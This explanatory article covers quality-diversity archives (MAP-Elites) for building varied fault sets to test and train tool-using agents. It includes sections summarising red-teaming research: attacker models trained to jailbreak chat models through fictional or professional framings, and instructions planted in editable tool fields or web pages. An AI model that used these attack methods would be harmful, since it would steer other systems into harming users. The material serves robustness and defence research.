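# Quality-diversity archives for keeping adversarial fault sets varied

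## Tool-using agents, faults and adversaries

A tool-using agent is a large language model that works through a task by calling other software, such as a search engine, a database or a payment service. These services can fail, so researchers simulate failures to find out which ones an agent can handle and to train it on the ones it cannot. An automated search can choose which failures to simulate, but it tends to settle on one kind and repeat it. A quality-diversity archive stores the failures the search finds in a way that keeps the collection varied.

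### The agent loop

An agent runs as a loop. The model reads the task and the record of everything so far, writes some reasoning, and then writes a tool call in a format that a program can parse. The program executes the call and appends the result, the tool return, to the text that the model reads next. The cycle repeats until the model writes a final answer instead of a call. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, train agents in a simulated travel agency and write the record of one run as

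H = (q, τ₁, a₁, o₁, …, τ_T, a_T)

where q is the traveller's request, τ_t the reasoning at step t, a_t the action, o_t the tool return, and a_T the finished itinerary. The successful runs that they collected for the first stage of training averaged 9.2 tool calls. Each call is a point where something can go wrong, and the agent has no view of the airline's database except through what the tools return.

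A travel-booking agent might have four tools. *Search* lists flights, *price* returns the current fare for one of them, *book* reserves a seat and returns a reference, and *pay* charges the traveller's card. In a suitable task from *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025), a benchmark of agent reliability, the agent must book the cheapest flight from London to Paris on a given date for a passenger called Bob. The database holds one flight at 500 and another at 300. At the end, a short program called a verifier inspects the database. The run succeeds if the cheaper flight has a confirmed reservation in Bob's name, regardless of the steps the agent took.

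A rollout is one complete run of the agent on a task. Two rollouts of the same task can end differently because the model samples its words at random. On Gupta's travel tasks, with no faults, an agent succeeded in 87.5% of single rollouts but in both rollouts of a pair only 75% of the time. One failed rollout is therefore weak evidence that a particular fault caused the failure.

### Faults and attacks

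A fault is a deliberate change to what a tool returns, when it returns it, or what it does to the environment's state. *Price* may return yesterday's fare. *Search* may hang until the call times out. *Book* may reserve a seat on the wrong date and still return a normal-looking reference. Gupta specifies a fault by its probability, its effect on the tool's response, and whether a retry can succeed. The method comes from chaos engineering, developed at Netflix, in which engineers make parts of a running system fail to check that the rest keeps working. Code between the agent and the tool draws a random number at each call to decide whether to let the call through, return an error, or alter the genuine return.

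A fault has no effect unless the agent encounters it, as *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) points out for tools that the agent never calls. Its experiments targeted tools from each task's reference solution, but faults that removed a tool or changed its format still fired in only 71% and 74% of trials, respectively. Timeouts, which can affect any tool, fired in 99%.

A fault family is a group of faults that work in the same way. Timeouts on *search* and *pay* belong to one family. An outdated fare and an inflated seat count belong to another, which consists of plausible but wrong values. A fault set is the collection of faults that a researcher uses to test or train an agent, called the target agent. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) replayed agents on nine public benchmarks, logged 177,700 tool returns, found 24,510 errors among them and sorted the errors into eight families. These families are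 based on observed failures, but a wrong fare that looks normal would not appear among the error messages.

The damage faults do depends heavily on how often they occur. In *Bench2Robust*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran seven models on ten groups of tasks and found lower success under faults in 69 of the 70 combinations, by as much as 46.7 percentage points. GLM-4.7, for example, fell from 64% to 52% on a set of 50 airline tasks. The setting was deliberately severe, with a 40% chance of a fault at each call and up to five random faults in a run. At a milder rate of around one call in six, Gupta found that a simple agent's success fell by 7.5%. Gupta also tested fault families one at a time. Agents succeeded in 98.75% of runs with timeouts alone and in 93.75% with rate limits alone, where the tool refuses a call because it has received too many requests. Each figure is based on 80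 runs, so the difference is four runs.

All of these are operational faults, which nobody causes in order to achieve a goal, as an attacker would. *ToolHazard* (2026) covers attacks in which someone plants an instruction in a text field that others can edit, and the agent later reads it during a normal tool call. For the booking agent, this field might be the free-text note on a flight listing. Under an operational fault, the agent fails if it does not book the right trip, but under an attack it fails if it does what the attacker wanted, even if it also books the right trip. An archive can hold either operational faults or attacks, since it requires only a score and a type for each item. But findings about one kind may not hold for the other, because an agent can learn to ignore stray instructions without learning to check a fare.

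### Training on a fixed list

Researchers usually expose agents to faults during reinforcement learning. The agent attempts each task many times, a verifier or a grading model scores the attempts, and the training algorithm makes the behaviour in the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The faults come from a list that people wrote beforehand.

Wu and colleagues used a list with only one fault, a message saying that the current tool is not available, and varied how often it appeared during training. They then tested a 3-billion-parameter model with no faults present. Training with the message on up to 5% of calls made little difference to the final success rate, but at 10% training slowed and success dropped clearly. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) has a longer list, which ranges from typing errors in the user's request to a timeout on the first tool call. *Agent-Reflex* injects faults from eight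 families at random but balances the families so that the agent meets the rare ones often enough to learn to recover from them.

With random fault injection, an agent that retries everything looks robust if a timeout happens to clear on the next call, while a sensible retry earns nothing if the timeout happens to persist. To avoid this, Chen and colleagues built *Bench2Robust* so that each rollout is fixed beforehand to call for retrying, switching to another tool, or giving up and telling the user.

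Two methods from 2026 add a schedule that makes the faults harder as the agent improves. Both use "noise" to cover trouble on the user's side as well as faults in tools. The first comes from the Chinese company Meituan's *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a 560-billion-parameter model. Its developers perturb instructions, to imitate ambiguous and changeable users, and tool returns, to imitate failed calls, inconsistent responses and partial results. They keep every task solvable, because training would otherwise penalise the agent for not finding a flight when its *search* tool never worked. Training starts with mild noise. The developers measure the gap between the agent's results with and without noise on the same tasks, and raise the difficulty and diversity of the noise once the agent is robust enough at the current level.

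The ablation compares the model before reinforcement learning with two trained versions. VitaBench covers food delivery, in-store services and travel, and τ²-Bench covers customer service for shops, airlines and telephone companies. Scores are percentages.

| Benchmark | Before reinforcement learning | Trained without noise | Trained with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| VitaBench | 10.0 | 28.6 | 29.3 |
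| VitaBench with noise | 6.3 | 13.3 | 20.5 |
| τ²-Bench | 78.8 | 87.1 | 88.2 |
| τ²-Bench with noise | 58.8 | 62.2 | 67.1 |

Ordinary training raised the clean VitaBench score by 18.6 points but the noisy score by only 7.0. Adding noise to training raised the noisy score by another 7.2 points without lowering the clean score. The comparison combines user noise and tool noise, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from tool faults.

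Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, apply much the same idea to two smaller models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, and set out the mechanism in more detail. They call the method NoisyAgent. On the user's side the noise makes requests vague, inconsistent or cluttered. On the tool side a second language model replaces some returns with errors, truncates them, puts wrong or contradictory information in them, or pads them with needless detail. Only some of the rollouts of each task receive noise: the share starts at zero and never exceeds one half. The schedule depends on the gap

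Δ = (success rate in clean rollouts) − (success rate in noisy rollouts)

and when Δ for a type of noise falls below 0.05, the share and the difficulty of that type go up.

NoisyAgent also grades the clean and noisy rollouts of a task separately. The algorithm judges a rollout with reward r by its advantage, (r − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. NoisyAgent computes μ and σ separately for the clean and noisy rollouts. If they shared one group, a clean rollout would often score above average merely because nothing had gone wrong in it.

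The ablation uses the 8-billion-parameter model on food-delivery tasks with noise. The untrained model scored 11.75%, training without noise gave 16.00%, and the full method gave 21.50%. Replacing the schedule with noise of constant difficulty gave 20.00%. Putting noise in every rollout gave 13.25%, which is worse than training without noise, and the score on clean tasks was also lower, at 14.75% compared with 21.25% after noise-free training. So most of the benefit came from keeping some rollouts clean. The schedule added 1.5 points, a small difference for an average of four runs. On airline tasks, the closest to the booking agent, the full method scored 38.00% under noise, compared with 32.50% for the same algorithm trained without noise.

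These gains call for caution because the noise in the test broadly resembles the noise the agent met in training. The test comes from *AgentNoiseBench* (2026), a benchmark that several of the same researchers built, and it divides noise into the same user side and tool side. The benchmark's discussion of future work describes a harder case, in which a vague request coincides with a slow and incomplete tool return. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their list of faults is not meant to be exhaustive, and it remains unknown how the agent would handle a fault outside it.

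### Letting an adversary choose

A schedule can increase the noise, but an adversary searches for the fault that the target agent handles worst. The adversary is a search process or a trained model that proposes faults and earns a reward when the agent fails. Similar set-ups exist in neighbouring domains. In *AgentSafeEvo* (2026), which concerns attacks, an attacker model uses feedback on which attacks succeeded to refine its tasks against a defender that is learning at the same time. *COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) treats the design of whole environments as a zero-sum game against the agent.

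An adversary rewarded for making an agent fail may not produce varied faults. Suppose it discovers that a stale fare reliably makes the booking agent pay the wrong price. Every further stale fare earns the full reward, so the adversary has little reason to try timeouts, and it ends up producing only one kind of fault while its success rate looks excellent. The proposed remedy is quality-diversity search, which *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) defines as a family of optimisation methods for finding solutions that are "individually high-performing and collectively diverse". Here, that would mean finding a strong fault of each kind instead of many versions of the strongest one.

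## Why a fault-searching adversary collapses

An adversary collapses when its output narrows to one or a few fault families while its success rate holds or rises. The success-rate condition separates collapse from failures such as producing only gibberish, which also narrows the output but can be detected from the falling success rate.

### How a small lead takes over

Suppose three fault families work against the booking agent. Stale fares make it fail 60% of the time, wrong dates 50% and timeouts 40%. The adversary starts with equal weight on each family and earns a reward of 1 when the agent fails and 0 otherwise. At every step it multiplies each family's weight by e raised to the family's average reward. After t steps, the share of family i, which succeeds at rate s_i, is

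p_i(t) = exp(s_i t) / Σ_j exp(s_j t)

Only the differences between success rates affect the shares. Stale fares have a success rate 0.1 higher than wrong dates, so the ratio of stale fares' share to wrong dates' share is exp(0.1t) after t steps, or about 148 to 1 after 50 steps.

| Steps | Stale fares | Wrong dates | Timeouts | Adversary's success rate | Effective number of families |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
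| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 50.0% | 3.0 |
| 10 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 55.8% | 2.3 |
| 20 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% | 58.5% | 1.6 |
| 50 | 99.3% | 0.7% | under 0.1% | 59.9% | 1.0 |

The last column is exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i), which equals 3 when three families have equal shares and 1 when a single family has the whole share. The adversary raised its success rate by about ten points but gave up two families that still work nearly as well. A smaller lead only delays the collapse. With a lead of one percentage point, reaching the same ratio of 148 to 1 would take 500 steps.

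Real training is messier than this rule but has the same tendency. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm, gives each of the adversary's attempts an advantage of (r − μ)/σ, the same kind that NoisyAgent gives its target agent. When the faults in the example are equally common, μ and σ are both 0.5. A stale fare then has an average advantage of +0.2, a wrong date 0 and a timeout −0.2, so training makes timeouts rarer even though they break the agent two times in five. Once stale fares dominate, μ is close to 0.6 and the average advantage of a wrong date also falls to −0.2. The formula does not depend on whether successful faults resemble one another.

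Researchers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which limits collapse. If the penalty has weight β and the starting shares are equal, the best trade-off gives each family a share proportional to exp(s_i/β). The best family's share is then about two thirds at β = 0.1 and 99% at β = 0.02. But a strong penalty also limits how far the adversary can improve the faults within each family.

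### Three patterns that resemble collapse

An adversary may repeat stale fares because other faults, such as wrong dates and timeouts, almost never make the agent fail. In that case, the adversary has found the agent's one weakness and has not collapsed. The share of faults from each family looks the same whether or not it has collapsed, so a researcher has to run faults from the abandoned families against the current agent to tell the difference. In the example above, wrong dates would still succeed half the time, which shows that the adversary has collapsed.

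The adversary can cycle between fault families when the agent trains alongside it. For example, once the agent learns to recheck fares, the adversary switches to timeouts, and it may return to stale fares later if the agent has forgotten what it learned. A snapshot of this process shows only one family, even though the whole run contains several. Cycling doesn't explain why an adversary narrows against a frozen agent, because the agent no longer adapts.

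Rewording makes a collapsed adversary look varied. *Price* might return 310 for one flight and 295 for another, with different airlines and dates around the numbers. Both are stale fares, but a measure that compares text will count them as variety because the strings differ.

### Collapse in attack prompts

The measurements of collapse come from red-teaming, in which people or models try to make a language model misbehave so that its developers can fix it. The adversary here is a model, the attacker, that writes prompts to draw harmful text from another model, the defender. The measurements therefore cover attacks on a chat model, not faults in tools.

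*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents AdvGRPO, a method that trains attackers and defenders with GRPO. The attackers became very effective, but during training they settled on a narrow set of framings. Falling entropy seemed the likely cause, meaning that the model concentrates its probability on fewer and fewer possible next words. The researchers therefore trained three 14-billion-parameter attackers for 200 steps each against GPT-4.1. The first had no remedy for falling entropy. The second received a bonus for entropy in the first five tokens (words or pieces of words) of each attack, where the attacker settles on a strategy. The third used OPEFO, which rescales the training signal for each token to keep total entropy roughly level. Each attacker then wrote eight attacks for every test request.

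| | No remedy | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final token entropy | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Attack success | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Overlap in wording (lower is more varied) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Distance in meaning (higher is more varied) | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The bonus raised both measures of variety a little but lowered success by about ten points. When the researchers read the attacks, they found that the bonus had mostly changed the wording, and the attacker still wrapped each request in a harmless fictional or professional scenario. OPEFO changed even the wording very little. The bonus was also hard to tune, since raising its maximum strength from 0.1 to 0.15 made the output incoherent. Spreading probability over more words mainly produces rewording. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that the collapse is in the attacker's strategies and that a remedy has to act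 on those.

The same work offers weak evidence that collapse harms the defender. A 7-billion-parameter defender trained against the 14-billion-parameter attacker gave harmful answers to 1.7% of WildGuardTest benchmark prompts, down from 23.7% before training. On DAN, a collection of jailbreaks that people had used in the wild, the rate fell only from 39.3% to 24.0%. AdvGame, a rival method that also trains both the attacker and the defender, reached 10.3% on DAN. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the narrow attacks may explain the weakness, but they did not test this by training a defender against a more varied attacker. AdvGame also uses a different training algorithm, so the comparison cannot show whether narrow attacks caused the gap.

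A replication by Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, gives the narrowing a number. It relies on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. At checkpoint u, the attacker writes eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests. For each request b, d_b(u) is the average distance between pairs of valid attacks. Attack Diversity Retention (ADR) compares this spread with that of the untrained attacker:

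ADR(u) = Σ_b d_b(u) / Σ_b d_b(0)

A value of 1 means the attacker has kept its initial spread. Before training, Tava set the threshold for a loss of diversity at 0.75 and required the whole 95% confidence interval to lie below it. The attacker's success against the original defender also had to rise by at least ten points, which matches the success condition in the definition of collapse.

Three runs, each with 24 attacker updates and 12 defender updates, ended with ADRs of 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63. Meanwhile, the share of requests on which the first attack succeeded rose from 4% to 85%, 0% to 58% and 0% to 77%. In two of the runs, ADR first climbed to 1.41 and 1.66, and no run met the criterion at the checks a third and two thirds of the way through. A researcher who stopped after a few updates could have concluded that training increases variety.

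Two details weaken the headline figure. The attacks grew longer during training, and longer attacks lie closer together in embedding space for reasons unrelated to strategy. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the final values rose to between 0.68 and 0.72, and all three intervals extended above 0.75. Tava also decided to end training after seeing intervals below the threshold in every run, partly for budget reasons, and this timing makes the intervals look more certain than they are.

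ADR also doesn't measure how many families of attack remain. In the first run, attacks framed as fiction or hypotheticals made up 79% of successes at the last update. In the third run they made up only 32%, and three other families each made up between 17% and 30%, but ADR was about the same as in the first. So the first run fits the definition of collapse well, while the third mainly shows attacks becoming more alike within several surviving families.

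### Where the narrowing starts

Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, looked for the cause of the collapse by running three versions of the training loop. One trained the attacker and defender together, one kept the defender frozen, and one halved the attacker's learning rate. All three used attack success as the only reward.

| | Trained together | Frozen defender | Half learning rate |
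|---|---|---|---|
| ADR after 12 updates | 0.89 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| ADR after 24 updates | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| First update with ADR below 0.75 | 16 | 10 | 19 |
| Share of attacks with the commonest opening, updates 21–24 | 83–88% | 80–92% | 62–77% |
| Success with that opening, updates 19–24 | 62% | 60% | 33% |
| Success with other openings, updates 19–24 | 52% | 47% | 23% |

The attacker's range of faults narrowed even when the defender never changed, and it narrowed sooner than against a learning defender. This is evidence against explaining the narrowing by cycling, or by a learning defender eliminating the attacker's alternatives one by one. Smaller training steps delayed the narrowing but did not prevent it.

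The success rates in the table are close to those in the worked example. When attacker and defender trained together, one four-word opening came to occupy more than four fifths of the output. Its success rate was ten percentage points higher than that of the other attacks, which still worked about half the time. That lead hardly seems to justify so much concentration. The advantages also followed the expected order. Attacks with the common opening averaged between +0.07 and +0.28 during updates 9 to 14. From update 17 their average was near zero, and the alternatives had turned negative, at −0.12 to −0.18. A measure based on shared three-word sequences would have missed the collapse. It hardly changed, because the attacks had few such sequences in common at any stage.

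Tava also found that in all 72 updates of the three earlier runs, including the first update, successful attacks were more alike than the full set of attacks. New attacks that resembled an earlier success did better than the rest by 10 to 15 points. These findings suggest a loop in which some patterns start with an advantage and the reward makes them more common.

The loop remains a hypothesis. Each version ran only once, and chance alone produced large differences. The first two versions had identical settings until after the second update, yet their ADR values at that point differed by 0.16. Tava did not test whether changing the reward would stop the narrowing. The edge may also come from the classifier that judged success rather than from the defender, in which case the attacker was partly learning what the classifier tended to count as success. And in the earlier runs, a family's share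 among successful attacks did little to predict whether it would grow at the next update, although the simple exponential rule implies that it should.

### Rewarding novelty

If the reward causes collapse, one remedy is to change the reward so that the adversary earns something for being different. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, tried this at OpenAI well before the AdvGRPO result. Their attacker makes several attempts in a row at the same goal. From the second attempt on, it earns a novelty reward of one minus the similarity to the closest earlier attempt. The full reward is a product:

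R = success × similarity to an example attack × novelty × brevity

with the terms that do not apply to an attempt held constant. Multiplication discourages the attacker from giving up on any one aim, since a low value anywhere drags down the whole.

In the jailbreak experiment, plain reinforcement learning succeeded 96% of the time, but its diversity score was only 0.02, meaning it wrote nearly the same attack each time. Prompting a model without training succeeded 1% of the time, with a diversity score of 0.24. The multi-step method succeeded 86% of the time, with a diversity score of 0.15.

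The brevity term is there because the attacker had learned to look novel by adding arbitrary text. Beutel and colleagues had a similar problem with topics, where the attacker reused one template for many harmful requests. They removed the part of the embedding that encodes the attacker's goal and measured novelty on the rest, which they call style. An older method that rewards curiosity scored 0.08 on diversity, four times the score of plain reinforcement learning, but human readers still found its attacks fairly uniform.

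In *CoFiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much topic distorts the usual embedding distance between prompts. They compared pairs of prompts that shared a harmful intent, a strategy, or both. With one embedding model and one list of strategies, the average similarity was 0.717 when both matched, 0.649 when only the intent matched, and 0.347 when only the strategy matched. The second embedding model and the second list gave the same pattern. An attacker rewarded for raw distance can therefore earn most of its reward by changing the topic, and when the topic is fixed, changing the strategy barely affects the distance.

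CoFiBreak rewards variety at two levels. For the coarse level, a language model labels the strategies in each attack from a fixed list. If p_k is the share of strategy k in one attack and p̄_k its average share in the group, the reward is

−Σ_k p_k ln p̄_k + 0.3 Σ_k p_k ln p_k

The first part is large when an attack uses strategies that are rare in the rest of the group. An attack that relies wholly on a strategy with an 80% share gets 0.22, while one that relies wholly on a strategy with a 5% share gets 3.0. The second part is larger for attacks that concentrate on few strategies at once. The fine level rewards distance from other attacks, measured after an algorithm removes the intent from the embeddings. This discourages the attacker from filling in the same template under each strategy.

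An attack qualifies for either reward only if its success score exceeds a threshold. In a test on 30 harmful requests, removing the threshold raised diversity from 0.26 to 0.32 but cut first-attempt success from 66.7% to 41.3%, because the attacker could earn rewards for unusual but ineffective attacks. With the threshold, CoFiBreak succeeded about as often as SEMA, an attacker trained only for success. On the AdvBench benchmark, at least one of ten attacks succeeded for 98.8% of requests, compared with 97.1% for SEMA, and diversity was about twice as high. Song and colleagues also counted strategies using a list of 397 that was not used in training. For equal numbers of successful attacks, CoFiBreak used 1.6 to 2.0 times as many strategies as SEMA against three leading commercial models. This count is better evidence of diversity than the embedding score, which resembles what the attacker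 was trained to raise. However, the coarse reward cannot detect strategies missing from its own list.

A novelty reward can also break the training. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) added one in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, work done at NVIDIA. Some runs produced attackers that were both more varied and more successful on unfamiliar goals. Other runs failed and left very poor attackers, which differs from collapse in the sense used here because the attackers lost success as well as variety. Their system already had another source of variety, since each prompt to the attacker included a specific example of the goal or a way to disguise the request as a suggestion for what to try. Among the trained attackers, the more successful ones also tended to be more varied, so the two aims need not conflict when the attacker gets ideas for what to try from something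 other than the reward.

Methods that combine success and novelty in one score require someone to choose how to weight them. When Song and colleagues increased the weight on diversity from 0.25 to 0.7 and then 1.5, the share of requests that had a success within five attempts fell from 100% to 93.3% and then 73.3%. An archive doesn't need this weighting, because faults compete on quality only with others of their own type.

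### What carries over to tool faults

None of these studies measures collapse in an adversary that searches for operational tool faults. The closest is a second experiment by Beutel and colleagues, in which the attacker planted instructions in web pages during training and in function-call results during testing. The attacks stayed fairly varied, and the full method succeeded 35% of the time. But the researchers could not compare it with plain reinforcement learning, because no general grader can tell whether an agent has followed a planted instruction. The experiment therefore does not show how far an ordinary adversary would have collapsed, and it tested attacks rather than operational faults.

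The derivation should carry over, because it requires only a reward for failure and families with unequal success rates. In Gupta's tests, the success rate for rate limits was five percentage points higher than for timeouts. If that lead were real, the exponential rule would turn it into a ratio of 148 to 1 after 100 steps. But the lead amounted to only a handful of runs, and an adversary working from samples of that size might settle on a family that did better by chance.

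Reworded duplicates should be easier to detect among tool faults than among prompts. When a program injects a timeout or replaces a fare with yesterday's, it can log the fault family, the tool and the call, so a researcher can count families without measuring distances between texts. This is harder when a language model writes the false return, as in NoisyAgent, because a model asked for a contradictory fare may produce a stale one instead.

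## How a MAP-Elites archive works

MAP-Elites, the most popular quality-diversity algorithm, keeps a table of types and stores the best item found so far of each type. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, wrote it for problems such as robot design, where an engineer may want the fastest tall robot and the fastest short one as well as the fastest overall. The name stands for Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites. "Phenotypic", a term from biology, means that an item's type depends on what it is like or what it does, not on the code that specifies it.

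### The algorithm

The search space contains every item that the search could propose. For the booking agent, each point x in this space fully specifies a fault, including which tool and calls it affects, how it changes what the tool returns, and how long the change lasts. A quality function f(x) scores the fault, and a descriptor function d(x) returns the few features that determine its type. The user divides each feature into categories or intervals, and a cell is a combination of one category or interval from each feature. There may be millions of possible faults but only a handful of cells, so many faults compete for the same cell.

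The search first seeds the archive with a number of random faults, G in the code below. Then, in each iteration, it picks a filled cell uniformly at random and mutates (changes) a copy of the fault stored there. The algorithm can also combine parts of two stored faults. The target agent then runs against the new fault, which determines the fault's quality and its cell. The new fault enters the archive if its cell is empty or if it scores higher than the cell's current occupant, called the elite.

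```
archive ← empty
repeat until the budget runs out:
    if fewer than G faults tried:
        x ← random fault
    else:
        x ← mutate(elite of a random filled cell)
    run the target agent against x
    q ← f(x);  c ← the cell that contains d(x)
    if archive[c] is empty or q > quality of archive[c]:
        archive[c] ← x, with quality q
return archive
```

The comparison near the end is the main difference from an ordinary search. A fault competes only with faults of its own type, which researchers call local competition. Lehman and Stanley argued for this in 2011 in work on evolving virtual creatures. They wrote that ranking every creature by speed is like making butterflies and bacteria compete with bears and badgers, which does not help find the fastest of each. *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume* compares cells to ecological niches, where individuals compete within a niche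 but species in different niches do not compete directly.

Mouret and Clune's earlier algorithm, MOLE, shows what can go wrong without local competition. It scored each candidate on its performance relative to the whole population and on its distance from the other candidates. A candidate in a crowded region of middling performers could be the best of its type and still score poorly on both, so the search could lose it. The novelty rewards for red-teaming attackers can cause the same problem because they also rank all attempts together.

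### Six faults on a grid

Suppose a developer sorts the booking agent's faults by two features, kind and persistence. The kind can be a timeout, a stale price, or a changed field name (the tool returns the right information under an unfamiliar label). A fault can occur once, last until the agent changes its action, for example by calling another tool, or last for the whole run. Three kinds and three levels of persistence make nine cells.

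The scores in this example are invented. A fault's quality is the share of 20 rollouts in which the agent fails, which is the simplest score but not always the best. The search starts with two random faults, A and B, and produces four more by mutation.

| Fault | Mutated from | Cell | Quality | Result in the archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: *price* always returns yesterday's fare | – | Stale price, permanent | 0.60 | Fills an empty cell |
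| B: the first *search* call times out | – | Timeout, once | 0.10 | Fills an empty cell |
| C: *price* always returns last week's fare | A | Stale price, permanent | 0.55 | Rejected, since A has 0.60 |
| D: *search* times out until the agent changes its query | B | Timeout, until the agent changes its action | 0.40 | Fills an empty cell |
| E: the first *pay* call charges the card but times out | B | Timeout, once | 0.45 | Replaces B |
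| F: *pay* always returns its confirmation under a new label | E | Changed field name, permanent | 0.70 | Fills an empty cell |

Faults E and F both lead the agent to think that the payment did not go through, so it pays twice. After the six trials, the archive looks like this:

| | Once | Until the agent changes its action | Permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | E (0.45) | D (0.40) | – |
| Stale price | – | – | A (0.60) |
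| Changed field name | – | – | F (0.70) |

Given the same six candidates in the same order, a search that keeps only the best fault would first store A, then discard B, C, D and E, and finally replace A with F. Training the agent on the result would not expose it to timeouts or stale prices, although such faults make it fail in 40% to 60% of runs.

Even this comparison overstates how well the single-best search would do, because in practice the search would have to produce its own candidates. It would discard B immediately and mutate only A. Since D, E and F all descend from B, it would have to find F, its eventual winner, by some other route.

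The archive also spreads the search evenly, since each of the four filled cells now has a 25% chance of supplying the next parent, whatever its score. The collapsing adversary described earlier would instead soon spend nearly all its effort on the strongest family.

### What the replacement rule guarantees

A fault can lose its place only to a better fault in the same cell, so a filled cell never becomes empty and its recorded quality never falls. If the search found a timeout that made the agent fail every time, the stale price scoring 0.60 would keep its place because it is in a different cell. The archive keeps a fault of every type the search has found, so the search also never has to rediscover stale prices after moving on to timeouts. This holds only while the agent stays fixed. If the agent trains further, the recorded scores apply to an earlier version of it, and the elites need to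 be tested again.

The rule doesn't affect what the mutation step proposes. If a language model writes the mutations and turns nearly everything into a stale price, the other two rows of the grid will stay almost empty. A developer can address this by asking the model for particular types of fault. Lim, Flageat and Cully (2024), in *Large Language Models as In-context AI Generators for Quality-Diversity*, showed a language model a sample of elites with their scores and features, then asked it for an item that belonged in an empty cell and scored about 20% higher than the best one shown. On mathematical test functions and simulated robots, this did better than ordinary MAP-Elites in most cases. However, the model may still return an item that doesn't belong in the requested cell.

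The archive keeps faults different only in the features that the developer chose, so near-copies can also fill several cells. For example, a fault that shows yesterday's fare could do so once, until the agent changes its action, or permanently, and these three versions would fill the whole stale-price row. An agent that never checks the date of a fare might fail against all three for the same reason. If the developer added an axis for the airline, faults that exploit this one weakness could fill dozens of cells.

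Some faults don't fit any cell in the grid. If *book* reserves a seat on the wrong date, the fault is not a timeout, a stale price or a changed field name, so the program must either reject it or put it in the wrong row. Mouret and Clune count this as a drawback of the algorithm, which cannot add new types of cell during the search.

The rule also doesn't ensure that every cell gets filled. Mouret and Clune note that a cell may be empty because no item of that type exists or because the search hasn't found one. With an added axis for the tool, for instance, the cell for a stale price from *pay* would stay empty if *pay* never returned a price. A low score is ambiguous in a similar way. *MAP-Elites enables Powerful Stepping Stones and Diversity for Modular Robotics* (2020) notes that a body shape with a poor score may be unable to do any better.

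Finally, a lucky score can keep a better fault out of a cell. Fault C lost to A by 0.05, which is one rollout in 20. If ten faults of the same type each make the agent fail half the time, the luckiest will on average score about 0.67 over 20 rollouts, and the archive will keep that score. A better fault with a true failure rate of 0.60 would usually fail to replace it. Testing the elites again on fresh rollouts would correct the inflated scores, but it would take more rollouts.

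### Stepping stones

In the example, the strongest fault descends from the weakest, B, a harmless timeout on *search*. One mutation moved the timeout to *pay*, producing E, and another kept *pay* but changed the kind of fault. B and E were stepping stones, which *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019) defines as waypoints, unknown in advance, that lead to a better solution but may not resemble it more closely at each step. A search that always follows the current best tends to get stuck at a local optimum, which no small change improves even though better solutions exist elsewhere. An archive keeps other starting points available.

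Mouret and Clune looked for stepping stones in an experiment that evolved small neural networks to recognise patterns. The archive's two axes were a network's total connection cost and its modularity, meaning how far it divides into separate parts. Most elites had a parent from the same region of the map, and none of those sampled had a parent more than halfway across it. But many of the good ones had a parent a medium distance away rather than in an adjacent cell. Mouret and Clune also traced the full ancestry of four elites. All four lineages began with the same random network and passed through many regions of the map.

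It is less clear whether these detours help. In the same experiment, MAP-Elites found a better single network than an ordinary evolutionary algorithm that sought only performance. In a second experiment, on soft robots that had to travel as far as possible in ten simulated seconds, it filled many more cells, but its best robots were not significantly better. Both sets of results come from a draft that Mouret and Clune call preliminary, and some of the robot runs had not finished. *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (2024) lists further experiments, from virtual creatures to route planning, in which quality-diversity search found a better single solution than searches that aimed only for the best. It suggests that wider exploration may explain these results.

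Mouret and Clune report that, in a more direct test in 2015, Nguyen and colleagues compared one archive with a separate search for each cell and found better solutions in each cell when a single search covered them all.

This comparison matters for tool faults because separate searches are a realistic alternative. Mouret and Clune point out that MAP-Elites is unnecessary when one can move directly through the space of features, since an exhaustive search would do. The booking agent's grid is close to that case, because a program can set the kind of fault and its persistence, then spend a ninth of the budget looking for the strongest fault in each cell. A joint search is worthwhile if faults from one cell lead to strong faults in another, or if a fault's cell depends on something only a rollout can reveal, such as how the agent reacts.

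Stepping stones also help only if mutation keeps something useful from the parent. F benefited from E because it kept the idea of interfering with *pay*. If a language model rewrites each fault from scratch, the choice of parent makes little difference. The experiments above concern networks, robots and routes, so they don't show how often a tool fault of one type leads to a better one of another type.

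### Other ways to divide the space

The number of cells in a grid grows exponentially with the number of axes. With three categories per axis, two axes make nine cells, five make 243, and ten make 59,049. Testing one fault per cell over 20 rollouts in the ten-axis grid would take nearly 1.2 million runs of the agent. Researchers call the structure that stores the elites a container, and the grid is one of several kinds.

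*Using Centroidal Voronoi Tessellations to Scale Up the Multi-dimensional Archive* (Vassiliades, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret, 2016) fixes the number of cells in advance, however many axes the descriptor space has. The method scatters one centre point per cell over the space, along with a much larger number of sample points. It repeatedly assigns each sample to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the average of its samples, which spreads the centres out. Each new item goes in the cell of the nearest centre, and the rest of the algorithm stays the same.

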